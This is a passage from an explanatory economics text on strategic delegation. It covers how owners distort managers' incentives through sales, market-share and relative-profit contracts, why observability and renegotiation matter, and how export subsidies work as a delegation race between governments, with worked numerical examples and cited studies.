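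Heifetz and colleagues were mainly studying evolution rather than delegation. Economists have often argued that firms and people who fail to maximise their payoffs eventually lose out to those who do. Heifetz and colleagues showed that when more successful types become more common, a population will generally not settle on pure payoff maximisation, because someone with a slightly different goal could do better. They noted that the same proof applies to a player who hires a delegate with different preferences.

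The proof uses the same two effects as the rule for small distortions. The player's own small change barely lowers the player's payoff, so whether the player gains or loses depends on how the others react. A small distortion in one direction or the other will therefore help, unless the others' reaction has exactly zero effect on the player's payoff. That can happen, for example when the players' actions do not affect each other, but such games are exceptional in a precise mathematical sense. The result holds for any number of players, and they need not be in identical positions.

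The theorem says only that one player can gain. It does not tell us whether everyone gains or loses when they all distort, which still depends on whether the actions are substitutes or complements. One of the paper's own examples includes both possibilities. Each player's true payoff is

(a − by − x)x,

where x is the player's own action, y is the other's, a is positive and b is between −1 and 1. Players can overestimate the return on their own action by some amount, which works like a bonus per unit. Under evolution, this amount settles at

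ab²/(4 + 2b − b²).

Because b is squared in the numerator, players overestimate their returns whether b is positive or negative. They all end up with less if b is positive, which makes their actions substitutes, and with more if b is negative, which makes their actions complements. When a is 60 and b approaches 1, the overestimate approaches 12, which is the equilibrium bonus in the quantity market.

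The proof applies only if players can change their actions by small amounts and no player is at the limit of what they can do in equilibrium. If players have only a few options, or are already doing as much as they can, a slight distortion may not change anyone's behaviour. A player can still gain by distorting their agent's goals in some of these games, but each game has to be checked separately.

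The theorem also assumes that players can see each other's goals perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues relaxed this assumption in the example above by letting each player see the other's bias with a random error of limited size. The players still did not settle on pure payoff maximisation, and results were similar when they could not see each other's preferences at all in some fraction of their encounters. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend the general theorem to games with noisy observation, because these usually have many equilibria and it is unclear which one the players would move to. Other researchers, however, have found in related models that pure payoff maximisation is stable when players can never observe anything about each other's preferences.

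## What the contract rewards and when firms avoid the loss

In quantity competition, the first owner to distort a manager's goals can earn a Stackelberg leader's profit by rewarding output, revenue, market share or profit relative to the rival's. Once both owners do this, their profits depend on which measure they reward. In the earlier market, where the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing, each owner's profit falls from 400 to 288 if both reward output. They lose less if both reward market share or both reward relative profit, because managers with those contracts react less to each other.

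### Output, revenue, market share and relative profit

Let s be the slope of the rival manager's reaction curve, so the rival changes its output by s for each unit the owner's firm adds. Total output then rises by 1 + s and the price falls by the same amount. The owner wants the firm to expand until the price equals (1 + s) times its output. When both owners reach that point, each firm makes

q = 60/(3 + s).

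With a sales bonus, s is −½ and each firm makes 24 units. If s is closer to zero, an owner gains less by pushing the rival to cut back, so both firms produce less and earn more.

| Contract | What the manager maximises in equilibrium | Effect on the reaction curve | Slope | Output of each firm | Profit of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only (direct play) | Profit | None | −0.50 | 20 | 400 |
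| Output or revenue | Profit plus 12 per unit | Shifts outwards in parallel | −0.50 | 24 | 288 |
| Market share | Profit plus 8.9 per percentage point of share | Bends outwards | −0.41 | 23.2 | 315 |
| Relative profit | Profit minus a third of the rival's profit | Rotates outwards | −0.33 | 22.5 | 337.5 |

Output and revenue share a row because, as shown earlier, they are equivalent when costs are known and above zero.

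The market-share figures follow from a formula that Ritz derived. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, one more unit from firm 1 raises its share by q₂/(q₁ + q₂)². When the firms are the same size, this gain barely changes if the rival slightly changes its output, but it shrinks as firm 1 expands. Firm 1's manager therefore has less reason to adjust to the rival. Ritz found that market-share contracts lead to softer competition than sales contracts for any number of identical firms, although the difference shrinks as the number of firms grows.

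A relative-profit contract subtracts a fraction f of the rival's profit from the firm's own. The manager's rule becomes

q₁ = (60 − (1 − f)q₂)/2.

Delbono and Lambertini (2020) point out in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* that this rotates the reaction curve. A higher f makes the manager cut back less as the rival expands, and at f = 1 the manager makes 30 units whatever the rival produces.

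When the goods are identical, relative-profit contracts have many equilibria, and only the one in the table is symmetric. Miller and Pazgal found that total output is the same in all of them, which here means 45 units, a price of 15 and a combined profit of 675. But each firm can make anywhere from 15 to 30 units, so its owner can earn anywhere from 225 to 450. In the most lopsided equilibria, one owner earns more than the 400 from direct play. The split can vary because each owner's best choice always brings the firm's price to 15, and when both goods have the same price, that determines only total output. If the goods differ even slightly, there are two prices, which together determine both outputs.

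### Which contract the owners would choose

Suppose each owner commits to a type of contract before setting its details. If one rewards market share and the other uses a sales bonus, the first firm takes 56% of the market and earns a profit of 346, while the second earns 270. An owner does better with market share whether the rival uses a sales bonus (346 instead of 288) or market share (315 instead of 270). The owners therefore do not need an agreement to move from sales bonuses to market share, and the move raises each firm's profit from 288 to 315.

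Relative profit does better still. Against a sales bonus, an owner can use f = 1, which fixes the firm's output at 30. The other owner then does best with a bonus of zero, and the profits are 450 and 225. *On the impact of managerial bonus systems on firm profit* (Jansen, van Lier and Van Witteloostuijn, 2009) compared bonuses based on pure profit, sales, market share and relative profit in markets with two and three firms, and relative profit did best throughout.

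Economists have disagreed about whether this also holds when the goods differ. Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis (*Endogenous managerial incentive contracts in a differentiated duopoly, with and without commitment*, 2010) concluded that owners would use market-share contracts when the goods are moderately close substitutes. Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn (*Managerial bonus systems in a differentiated duopoly*, 2012) replied that relative profit remains the best choice.

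The ranking matters only if owners can commit to a type of contract. Manasakis and colleagues found that without that commitment, every type is a best response to the rival's contract. Once the rival's contract is fixed, an owner's best outcome is the most profitable point on the rival manager's reaction curve, and the owner can reach it with any of these contracts. The slope of the owner's own manager's curve matters only if the other owner sees it in time to respond.

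Owners could avoid the loss if they could bind their managers to a fixed output. The slope would then be zero, and the formula gives 20 units each and a profit of 400, as in direct play. Each owner would also prefer this contract to a sales bonus, whichever of the two the rival used. The loss therefore depends on contracts that let managers react to each other. Owners may still want such contracts, because a manager with a fixed quota cannot adjust when demand or costs change.

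Limiting the available contracts can also change the result. Delbono, Lambertini and Marattin (2015), in *Strategic Delegation under Cost Asymmetry*, discuss a model by Sen and Stamatopoulos in which owners can reward only pure profit or pure revenue. In equilibrium, one owner chooses revenue and the other profit. Suppose a unit costs 24 and the price is 84 minus total output. Rewarding pure revenue then has the same effect as a bonus of 24 per unit. If only one owner does this, that owner earns 432 and the other earns 144. If both do, each earns 112, so the second owner does better by sticking with profit. When Delbono and colleagues let owners mix profit and revenue in any proportion, both owners again distorted their managers' goals.

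In this market, both owners lose in the symmetric equilibrium with each of the standard contracts, from 16% with relative profit to 28% with sales bonuses. If they could make a binding agreement on one of the contracts in the table, they would choose profit only.

### Contracts that reproduce collusion

Under some contracts, owners earn more than they would by setting output themselves. In the formula for q, a positive slope means that each manager expands when the other does, which discourages both owners from expanding. If each manager matched 90% of any increase by the rival, each firm would make 15.4 units and each owner would earn 449.7, almost the 450 each could get by colluding. Owners could make managers behave this way by paying a bonus per unit that rises steeply with the rival's output.

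A contract can also depend directly on the rival's contract. Miller and Pazgal describe a 1991 result by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, who showed that such contracts can support any outcome where no player can do better without another doing worse. For example, each contract could require the manager to make 15 units if the rival has the same contract, and 20 otherwise. If both owners used this contract, each would earn 450. An owner who switched to another contract would face a rival making 20 units and could earn at most 400.

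Delbono and Lambertini are more concerned with ordinary contracts that put a positive weight on the rival's profit. In the earlier price-setting example, such contracts raised the price from 0.667 to 0.75. They compare this with tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the other. Their formula implies that tacit collusion could sustain a price of 0.75 if firms valued next period's profit at least about 14% as much as this period's. Firms that valued it less could still reach that price through their managers' contracts.

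Under quantity competition, the theory predicts a negative weight on the rival's profit. But Delbono and Lambertini cite a 1999 study by Aggarwal and Samwick, which found that executives' total pay tended to rise with rivals' profits. They argue that this pattern should interest antitrust authorities, particularly in industries where limited capacity makes competition resemble the quantity model. The pattern doesn't prove collusion, though, because boards might also raise pay when the whole industry is doing well so that competitors don't hire their managers away.

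### When one firm is much more efficient

As an earlier example showed, a firm with much lower costs than its rival can gain even when both owners use sales bonuses. When the strong firm has no costs and the weak one pays 15 per unit, the best bonus is 18 at the strong firm and 3 at the weak firm, whose margin is too small to justify more.

Delbono and colleagues nevertheless found a prisoner's dilemma at every cost gap they allowed, which in this market would mean gaps of up to 7.5 per unit. Their profit formulas show that when both owners use bonuses, the strong firm earns more than under direct play once the gap exceeds about 13. The weak firm still earns less, and it stops producing when the gap reaches 20.

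The strong firm needs a larger cost advantage to gain from delegation when each extra unit costs more to produce than the last. *A note on managerial delegation with asymmetric and convex costs* (2015) models the cost of producing q units as wq + q², where w is lower for the more efficient firm. If the weak firm's w is 39.6, the strong firm's must be below about 6 for it to gain. Even if the strong firm's w is 0, delegation raises its profit only from 428.7 to 429.3. A cost advantage therefore does little to help a firm avoid the loss when marginal cost rises noticeably with output.

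### When buyers want a large network

Extra output can help both firms when buyers value a product more because others use it, as with a messaging service. *A note on managerial delegation with asymmetric and convex costs* mentions a 2013 result by Bhattacharjee and Pal that firms earn more with delegation than without it if these network effects are strong.

We can add a network effect to the quantity market using the form of demand in Scrimitore, in *Endogenizing managerial delegation*. The price becomes

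60 + nY − Q,

where Q is total output, Y is the total that buyers expect, and n measures the strength of the network effect. Buyers see the managers' contracts and predict total output correctly. The managers then choose their outputs, treating buyers' expectations as fixed.

| Network effect n | Profit of each owner in direct play | Profit of each owner when both use sales bonuses |
|---|---|---|
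| 0 | 400 | 288 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 675 |
| 0.8 | 1,837 | 1,869 |
| 0.9 | 2,500 | 3,867 |

When n is 0.9, both owners would earn most if each firm made 150 units. But profit-seeking managers make only 50 each, because once buyers have formed their expectations, more output would just lower the price. If buyers see in advance that managers get a sales bonus, they expect a large network and will pay more. Each firm then makes about 206 units, which is more than the best level of 150, but both firms earn more than they would at 50.

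Both owners gain from using bonuses only if n, the strength of the network effect, is above about 0.79; below that, they still lose. At 0.79, an extra unit of output that buyers correctly expect lowers the price by only about a fifth as much as it would without the network effect.

### When managers bargain over their own pay

So far, owners have set the bonus themselves. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, instead let the owner choose whether to reward sales, and then let owner and manager bargain over the size of the bonus. They settle on the bonus that maximises

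(owner's profit)^(1 − k) × (manager's objective)^k,

where the manager's objective is profit plus the total bonus, and k is the manager's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Managers want a larger bonus than the owner would choose, so a powerful manager pushes output beyond the level that is best for the owner. With k at one-half, the profits in our market are as follows.

| | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 rewards sales |
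|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 rewards profit only | Owner 1 earns 400, owner 2 earns 400 | Owner 1 earns 56, owner 2 earns 338 |
| Owner 1 rewards sales | Owner 1 earns 338, owner 2 earns 56 | Owner 1 earns 128, owner 2 earns 128 |

If the rival rewards only profit, an owner no longer gains by rewarding sales. Both owners can therefore keep earning 400 without a binding agreement. But if each expects the other to reward sales, both will do so and earn only 128, compared with the 288 they would earn if they set the bonuses themselves. Both outcomes are equilibria whenever k is above one-third, but below that the usual dilemma remains.

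Managers need much less power to change the outcome when the goods are not identical. Fanti and colleagues analysed this case in their paper on bargaining and sales delegation. Suppose an extra unit from the rival lowers a firm's price by half as much as an extra unit of its own. Their formulas then imply that rewarding profit alone is the only equilibrium once k exceeds about 0.09.

Firms can avoid the loss this way only if owners can refuse to reward sales at all. The model gives owners that choice even when managers have most of the power over the size of the bonus. If a powerful manager could also insist on a bonus, bargaining would make the owners' losses worse.

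Bargaining with a supplier can remove the incentive too. In Scrimitore's model, two firms buy an essential input from the same supplier, and all three negotiate a price per unit and a fixed fee to maximise their combined profit. If a firm has an aggressive manager, the three set a higher input price to stop it from overproducing, so total output does not change. When the firms compete on quantity, neither owner then gains by hiring such a manager, with or without network effects.

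## Why the rival must see the instructions and believe they will last

A rival will not cut its output in response to a sales bonus it does not know about. The examples so far assume that both firms see each other's contracts before the managers choose their outputs, and that nobody changes a contract afterwards. If either assumption fails, the owner may do better with a manager who cares only about profit.

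### What an owner gains by reverting in secret

In the quantity market, where the price is 60 minus total output, each firm makes 24 units and each owner earns 288 when both owners pay a bonus of 12. Suppose owner 1 secretly cancels the bonus. Firm 2 still expects firm 1 to make 24 units, so it makes 24 itself. Without the bonus, firm 1 makes 18 units, the most profitable response to 24. The price rises from 12 to 18, and owner 1 earns 324 instead of 288.

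An owner who is the only one paying a bonus is also tempted to cancel it in secret. With a bonus of 15, the owner's firm makes 30 units, the rival makes 15, and the owner earns 450. If the owner secretly cancelled the bonus while the rival still made 15 units, the firm would make 22.5 units and the owner would earn 506. In general, a bonus of k makes the manager produce k/2 units more than is best for the owner, given what the rival makes, and cancelling it in secret adds k²/4 to the owner's profit.

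The rival can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe in an announced bonus that the owner could secretly cancel. It will expect the owner's firm to produce whatever output is most profitable. Both owners are in this position, and the only outputs at which neither gains from a secret change are those of direct play, 20 units each. The race therefore ends, and each owner earns 400.

Secrecy has the opposite effect on owners who compete on price. In the earlier price-setting market, both owners chose softer managers, and each charged 0.75 and earned 0.469. An owner who secretly went back to telling the manager to maximize profit would cut the price to about 0.69 and earn 0.473. If neither owner can rule this out, prices fall back to 0.667 and profits to 0.444.

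Two owners who compete on quantity would both be better off if all contracts were secret, but neither would choose to keep its own secret. Owner 1 earns more with a visible contract whether owner 2's contract is hidden (450 rather than 400) or visible (288 rather than 225), and the same is true for owner 2. Both therefore publish their contracts if they can do so credibly, and both go back to distorting their agents' goals, so each earns 288 instead of 400.

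### Contracts that outsiders cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still work as a commitment. Such a contract cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract fully solves the ordinary problems between them.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that hidden delegation leaves the outcome unchanged if players move simultaneously and the game has only one equilibrium. The quantity game meets both conditions. They note that this result undermines the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, since outsiders cannot see most real contracts.

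However, Katz also argued that the two conditions usually fail in practice, but that terms written for ordinary reasons can still commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose a salesperson works hard only if paid a commission. A rival can guess that there is a commission without seeing the contract, and the owner will not secretly cancel it, because the salesperson would stop working hard. If the commission also leads the salesperson to sell more than the owner would, the rival will take that into account. But the owner cannot gain by raising the commission to intimidate the rival, because the rival would not see the increase.

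### When the rival gets an unreliable report

A rival might instead learn about the commitment from a source that is occasionally wrong. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a slight chance of error eliminates the advantage of moving first. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested this with a small game in which a leader chooses an output and a follower responds after getting a report of it. The payoffs are in German marks.

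| | Follower cuts back | Follower makes its usual output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a large output | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader makes its usual output | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

If reports are always right, the leader produces the large output, the follower cuts back and the leader earns 4.80. Suppose instead that 1% of reports are wrong. If the follower is certain the leader has produced the large output, it will treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and cut back anyway. But then the leader can earn 6.40 by producing its usual output, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium has both producing their usual output, which gives the leader 3.20.

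Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. This game also has an equilibrium in which the leader makes the large output 99% of the time. A report of the usual output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower takes it seriously enough to respond with its own usual output about half the time, which is just enough to remove the leader's incentive to cheat more often. The leader earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect reports, and would still earn 4.60 if 10% of reports were wrong.

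The players in the experiment came much closer to this second equilibrium. Each group had 20 leaders, who met a different follower in each of five rounds. When 1% of reports were wrong, the number of leaders choosing the large output rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14, the same final number as in the group with perfect reports. Followers mostly believed reports of a large output, failing to cut back in only 16 of 212 cases. However, the leaders chose outputs rather than contracts, and had only two to choose from. Huck and Müller thought a wider choice might lead to results between the two equilibria.

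In a delegation race, both owners commit at once. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) covers games with several leaders and followers. It shows that, except in games with exact payoff coincidences, at least one backward-induction outcome of the game with perfect reports is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when reporting errors are rare. The race can therefore continue even if reports of the owners' instructions are occasionally wrong.

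A similar problem arises if reports are accurate but cost something to obtain. A follower who is already certain what the leader has done will not pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep the commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing can leave players with the same payoffs as if the leader's action were hidden, but commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that real rivals are almost never certain about each other's behaviour, so they will usually want to check.

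Commitment works better when the rival either sees it clearly or knows that it has seen nothing. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's two-output example, the leader can commit without randomising if the follower sees the leader's choice at least three-quarters of the time. In the larger quantity market, commitment weakens gradually as visibility falls. Suppose each manager has a 50% chance of seeing the other firm's contract, and nobody else knows whether they have. Each owner can then count on only half the usual reaction, on average, so the equilibrium bonus falls from 12 to about 5.5 and each owner earns 357. If the chance is 90%, each owner earns 304, not much more than the 288 they earn when both managers always see the other's contract.

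### When owner and manager can change the contract later

Even if an owner publishes the contract, the owner and manager may later agree in private to replace it. Cancelling a bonus of 12 earns the owner an extra 36 if the rival still expects the bonus to apply. The owner can share this with the manager through a higher salary, so both gain. Koçkesen and Ok note that if renegotiation is free and the owner and manager have the same information, delegation cannot commit the owner, whether or not the rival saw the original contract.

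The argument is weaker when managers know things that owners do not, such as how costly it is for them to increase output. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models two principals who announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret. It finds that an announcement can still influence the rival, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how the rival's action affects the principal directly. The same two properties determined the direction of distortion earlier.

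A public contract can still matter in such a model because the manager will reject a replacement that leaves them worse off. An owner who does not know the manager's costs cannot tell exactly how much to offer, so the original contract still affects what they agree on.

Renegotiation can also be expensive. In the quantity market, both bonuses of 12 would remain credible if replacing the contract cost an owner more than 36. If it cost only 9, the largest credible bonus would be 6, because secretly cancelling a bonus of 6 is worth 9 to the owner. Both owners would then offer 6 and earn 352 each, so a contract that is somewhat hard to change produces a milder race.

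### When hidden delegation still matters

Katz's result leaves more room for delegation when players move in turn. Koçkesen and Ok use a bargaining game in which a proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Now suppose the responder can hire a delegate who gets paid only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. The proposer can see that there is a delegate but not what the contract says.

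Hiring a delegate costs money, so the responder would gain nothing by hiring one who accepts $1. A proposer who realizes this will conclude that the delegate is tough and offer $5. There is also an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody because the proposer would assume that any delegate was soft. Koçkesen and Ok consider this assumption unreasonable because no sensible responder would pay for a soft delegate.

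The tough delegate accepts $5, just as the responder would, and never has to carry out the threat to refuse $1. The responder therefore has nothing to gain by secretly changing the contract beforehand. If the proposer offered $1 anyway, the responder would want the delegate to accept it, but changing the contract would not be worthwhile if it cost $1 or more. In the quantity market, by contrast, the manager with a bonus makes 24 units when 18 would be more profitable, so the owner could gain by secretly changing the contract.

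The same reasoning applies to markets in which one firm produces first. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that the second firm will usually delegate even if its contract is hidden, while the first will not. For example, the second manager's contract might reward flooding the market if the first firm produces more than 15 units. If the first firm stops at 15, the second can produce 22.5, the amount its owner wants. An ordinary sales bonus would not work as well. In the earlier model by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the second owner pays a bonus of 20 and earns 300. If the contract were hidden, the owner could cancel the bonus once the first firm had produced 20 units and earn 400 instead.

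When both sides can hire delegates in secret, the result need not be a race. Koçkesen and Ok describe a follow-up analysis in which two principals can sometimes use hidden delegates so that both do better than if they played the game themselves.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found cases in which hidden delegation helps the principal, even though the principals could have played the game themselves. Whether it helps depends on the chance that the rival sees the contract, whether the game is repeated, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions. An agent given incentives is paid according to the results and decides what to do, while an agent given instructions has to follow a fixed plan.

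### What makes an objective credible

An owner who wants to influence a rival must let the rival know the manager's objective and convince the rival that the objective will not change. Most available methods do one of these better than the other.

| Method | Does the rival learn the objective? | Does the objective stay in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Yes, if the rival trusts the published terms | Only if later changes and side agreements must also be public |
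| Reputation | Yes, if the rival can see past behaviour | Yes, while future profits matter enough |
| Costly replacement | No | Yes, if changing the contract costs more than the owner would gain |
| An agent's fixed character | Only if the agent is well known | Yes, unless the owner replaces the agent or pays for different behaviour |
| Ordinary reasons for the same terms | Often, because the rival can guess them | Yes, because the owner wants to keep them anyway |

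A firm may disclose its manager's contract by choice or because the law requires it. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (2018) used a US disclosure rule on executive pay to test the theory. But publishing a contract does not help much if the owner can secretly promise the manager a different reward, or if a user can rewrite an AI agent's instructions after showing them to a rival.

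Reputation works only when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two firms in the quantity market meet every year and can see each other's outputs afterwards. An owner who secretly cancels the bonus of 12 gains 36 that year. If the rival never believes that owner's announcements again but keeps its own credibility, the cheating owner becomes the follower and earns 225 a year instead of 288. Keeping the bonus is then worthwhile if the owner values next year's profit at least 36% as much as this year's. But if both owners lost their credibility together, each would earn 400 a year, so neither would have a reason to protect its reputation for aggression.

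A manager's character can be harder to change than a contract. Schelling's commander of known motivation would carry out a threat without a bonus, and an owner cannot remove a manager's love of market share by amending a contract. The owner could still dismiss the manager, so character works best as a commitment when the manager is costly to replace. The rival must also know the manager's character, which gives owners a reason to hire people with a public record of fighting for market share.

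## Export subsidies as a delegation race between governments

A government can commit itself more openly than most firms, because its subsidies usually appear in laws and public budgets. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that this ability gives a government a reason to subsidise an exporter that competes with a foreign firm. If both governments subsidise their firms, both countries can end up worse off.

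### A subsidy that works like a sales bonus

In Brander and Spencer's model, two countries each have one exporting firm. The firms sell all their output in a third country, so neither government has to consider buyers at home. Brander calls this a third-market model in *Strategic trade policy*. Each government first sets a subsidy per unit exported, and the firms then choose their outputs. Each government wants to maximize national income from the trade, which is its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

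Here the government is the principal and the firm is the agent. A subsidy per unit affects the firm exactly as a sales bonus affects a manager, and the government subtracts the subsidy from the firm's profit when it calculates its own payoff, as the owner did with the bonus. The earlier results therefore carry over for the quantity market, where the price is 60 minus total output and production costs nothing. If only one government offers a subsidy, its best choice is 15 per unit. In equilibrium, both offer 12.

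| | Price | Firm 1's profit, with subsidy | Cost to country 1's taxpayers | Country 1's net income | Country 2's net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 20 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Only country 1 subsidises | 15 | 900 | 450 | 450 | 225 |
| Both subsidise | 12 | 576 | 288 | 288 | 288 |

When only country 1 subsidises, its firm's profit rises by 500 and its taxpayers pay 450, so the country gains 50. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. The gain comes from the foreign firm cutting its output from 20 units to 15.

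When both governments subsidise, each country's income falls from 400 to 288, while each firm's earnings rise from 400 to 576. Taxpayers bear the whole loss. An owner can offset a manager's bonus by lowering the fixed salary, but the governments in this model let the firms keep the subsidies. Exporters can therefore gain by lobbying for a subsidy race that makes their countries poorer.

Desai and Hines, in *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies*, studied American exporters' share prices on 18 November 1997, when the European Union announced that it would complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about a US tax exemption for part of exporters' profits. The shares fell sharply, which is evidence that the exemption was worth money to the firms. The fall does not show whether the United States as a whole gained from the exemption.

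Governments can get into the same race by subsidising research. In *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, Spencer and Brander found that each country has an incentive to capture more of a profitable industry through subsidies, but that the countries are jointly worse off when they all subsidise.

### Why price competition calls for a tax

The case for a subsidy depends on how the firms compete. Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that a subsidy is often the best policy when firms compete on quantity, but an export tax is generally best when they compete on price.

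In their analysis, the right policy depends on the difference between how the foreign firm will respond and how the home firm assumes it will. When firms compete on quantity, the home firm treats its rival's output as fixed, so it ignores the benefit of making the rival cut back. A subsidy corrects for this by leading the home firm to produce more. When firms compete on price, the home firm ignores that its rival would partly match a price increase, so it charges less than would be best for its country, and a tax leads it to charge more. If the home firm's assumption about its rival were correct, the government could not improve on free trade.

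The reversal appears in the earlier price-setting market, where each firm charges 0.667 and earns 0.444 under direct play. If both governments choose their best policy, each taxes exports by about 0.09 per unit. Like the sales penalties described earlier, these taxes raise the price to 0.727 and each country's income to 0.463. This time the countries gain but the firms lose, because each firm keeps only 0.405 after tax. An exporter would prefer a subsidy in either kind of market, so the government can learn little from its lobbying about which policy would help the country.

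A government that misjudges the form of competition can lose more than it hoped to gain. Suppose one government in this market pays a subsidy of 0.107 per unit, the best amount if firms set quantities and the other government does nothing. The country gains about 0.002 if the firms do set quantities, but loses about 0.008 if they set prices. The government would have to be about 78% sure that firms set quantities for this subsidy to pay off on average.

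### What else a government would need to know

The best subsidy depends on the number of home firms because they compete with each other. In the quantity market, if the other country has one unsubsidised firm, country 1 earns the most when it exports 30 units. A single home firm would make only 20 without help, so the best subsidy is 15 per unit. Two home firms would make 15 each, for a total of 30, so the best subsidy is zero. Three would make 36 between them, so the government should tax them 5 per unit to reduce the total to 30. In the working-paper version of their article, Eaton and Grossman (1983) similarly found that the best policy with several home firms is an export tax, provided that each firm correctly predicts how the others will respond.

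Subsidies also cost the economy more than the firm receives, because the taxes that pay for them discourage work and investment. Suppose each $1 of subsidy costs the economy $1.20. The equilibrium subsidy in the quantity market then falls from 12 to about 3.5, and each country earns 359 instead of 288. If each $1 costs more than about $1.33, neither government gains by subsidising. Costly taxation therefore makes the race milder, much as costly contract changes do.

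A subsidy can also attract new firms. Suppose the two existing firms have already paid for their factories, but a newcomer would have to spend 400 on one. Without subsidies, a newcomer would earn only 225 before paying for the factory, so none enters. If country 1 offers a subsidy of 15, a second firm there can earn 506 before paying for the factory, so it builds one. The price falls to 7.5, and country 1's two firms together bring in 337.5 from buyers, which is less than the new factory cost. With one firm and no subsidy, the country earned 400.

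Helping one industry may also hurt another. Dixit and Grossman, in *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, examined export industries that all depend on the same scarce input, such as scientists. If the government subsidises one industry, that industry bids up scientists' pay and raises costs for the others. The government gains overall only if it picks an industry whose extra profit exceeds what the others lose.

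Some of these considerations can favor subsidies. Eaton and Grossman note that when some of the output is sold at home, a production subsidy can help by lowering a price that is too far above the cost of production. But a government would have to weigh all these effects for a particular industry, and much of its information about costs and demand would come from firms that want the subsidy.

### The Dutch and English East India companies

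In one historical case, the distortion came from managers' pay rather than from a subsidy. The Dutch East India Company, which the Dutch state chartered in 1602, competed with the English East India Company to bring pepper and other goods from Asia to Europe. Mujumdar and Pal's *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly* reports the economist Douglas Irwin's 1991 finding that the Dutch company tied managers' pay partly to sales from that year onwards, while the English company paid its managers only for profit. This made the Dutch company a Stackelberg leader.

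Institutional obstacles kept the English company from offering its managers a similar scheme, so only one side distorted its agents' goals. The case therefore supports the first half of the theory, that a principal can gain by distorting alone, but it does not show what would have happened if both companies had rewarded sales.

The difference in pay alone would not show which company was leading. Mujumdar and Pal modelled two firms that produce in two periods and can see each other's early output. If costs stay the same or fall moderately between the periods, there is an equilibrium in which one owner rewards only profit and the other only revenue, but the firm that rewards profit is the leader. Irwin's conclusion therefore depends on evidence about how the companies traded as well as how they paid their managers. The Dutch may also have had other reasons to reward sales, such as the difficulty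 of calculating profit on voyages that lasted years.

### Agreements not to subsidise

Two governments in a subsidy race would both gain by agreeing to stop, but each would then be tempted to subsidise alone. Suppose that if one government cheats, the other starts subsidising the next year and both continue indefinitely. With the incomes in the subsidy table, the cheating government gains 50 in the first year and loses 112 in every later year. It does better to keep the agreement if it values next year's income at least 31% as much as this year's. If the other government takes two years to notice the subsidy, that threshold rises to 56%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if governments have to disclose their subsidies promptly.

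The WTO's agreement on subsidies, in force since 1995, bans most subsidies that depend on exporting and lets members challenge other subsidies that harm their industries. If a member loses a case and keeps the subsidy, the WTO can authorise the country that brought the case to put tariffs on the subsidising country's goods. These tariffs can cover unrelated products, which gives other exporters in the subsidising country a reason to oppose the subsidy.

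An importing country can also charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff meant to offset a foreign subsidy. *Countervailing Duty Laws and Subsidies* examines whether duties set under the rules of GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, always protect the importing country's firms. In theory, an exporting country can still gain from a small subsidy for extra production capital, even if the importer charges the highest duty allowed. In the third-market model, the importing country has no firms to protect, so it has no reason to use these duties to help the rival exporter.

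Buyers benefit from the race because subsidies lower the price from 20 to 12. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argue in *Strategic Trade, Competitive Industries and Agricultural Trade Disputes* (2001) that limits on export subsidies can help exporting governments at the expense of importing countries. In the quantity market, an agreement to stop subsidising costs buyers more than the two exporting countries gain, so it leaves the world as a whole worse off.

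### Boeing and Airbus

Large passenger aircraft are an obvious place to look for such a race, because two firms dominate the market and both have had government support. But the market only partly fits the third-market model, because some of the buyers who benefit from lower prices are European. Airbus gets about a third of its revenue from Europe (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*).

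In 1992 the United States and the European side agreed to limit government support for aircraft production. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated in *Airbus versus Boeing revisited* (2004) that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement, consistent with a 5% increase in manufacturers' marginal costs. The estimate supports the idea that subsidies had acted like a cut in the cost of each aircraft. It also fits Bagwell and Staiger's argument that buyers can lose when exporters' governments limit subsidies. But the price change does not show whether either side's earlier subsidies were worth their cost to taxpayers.

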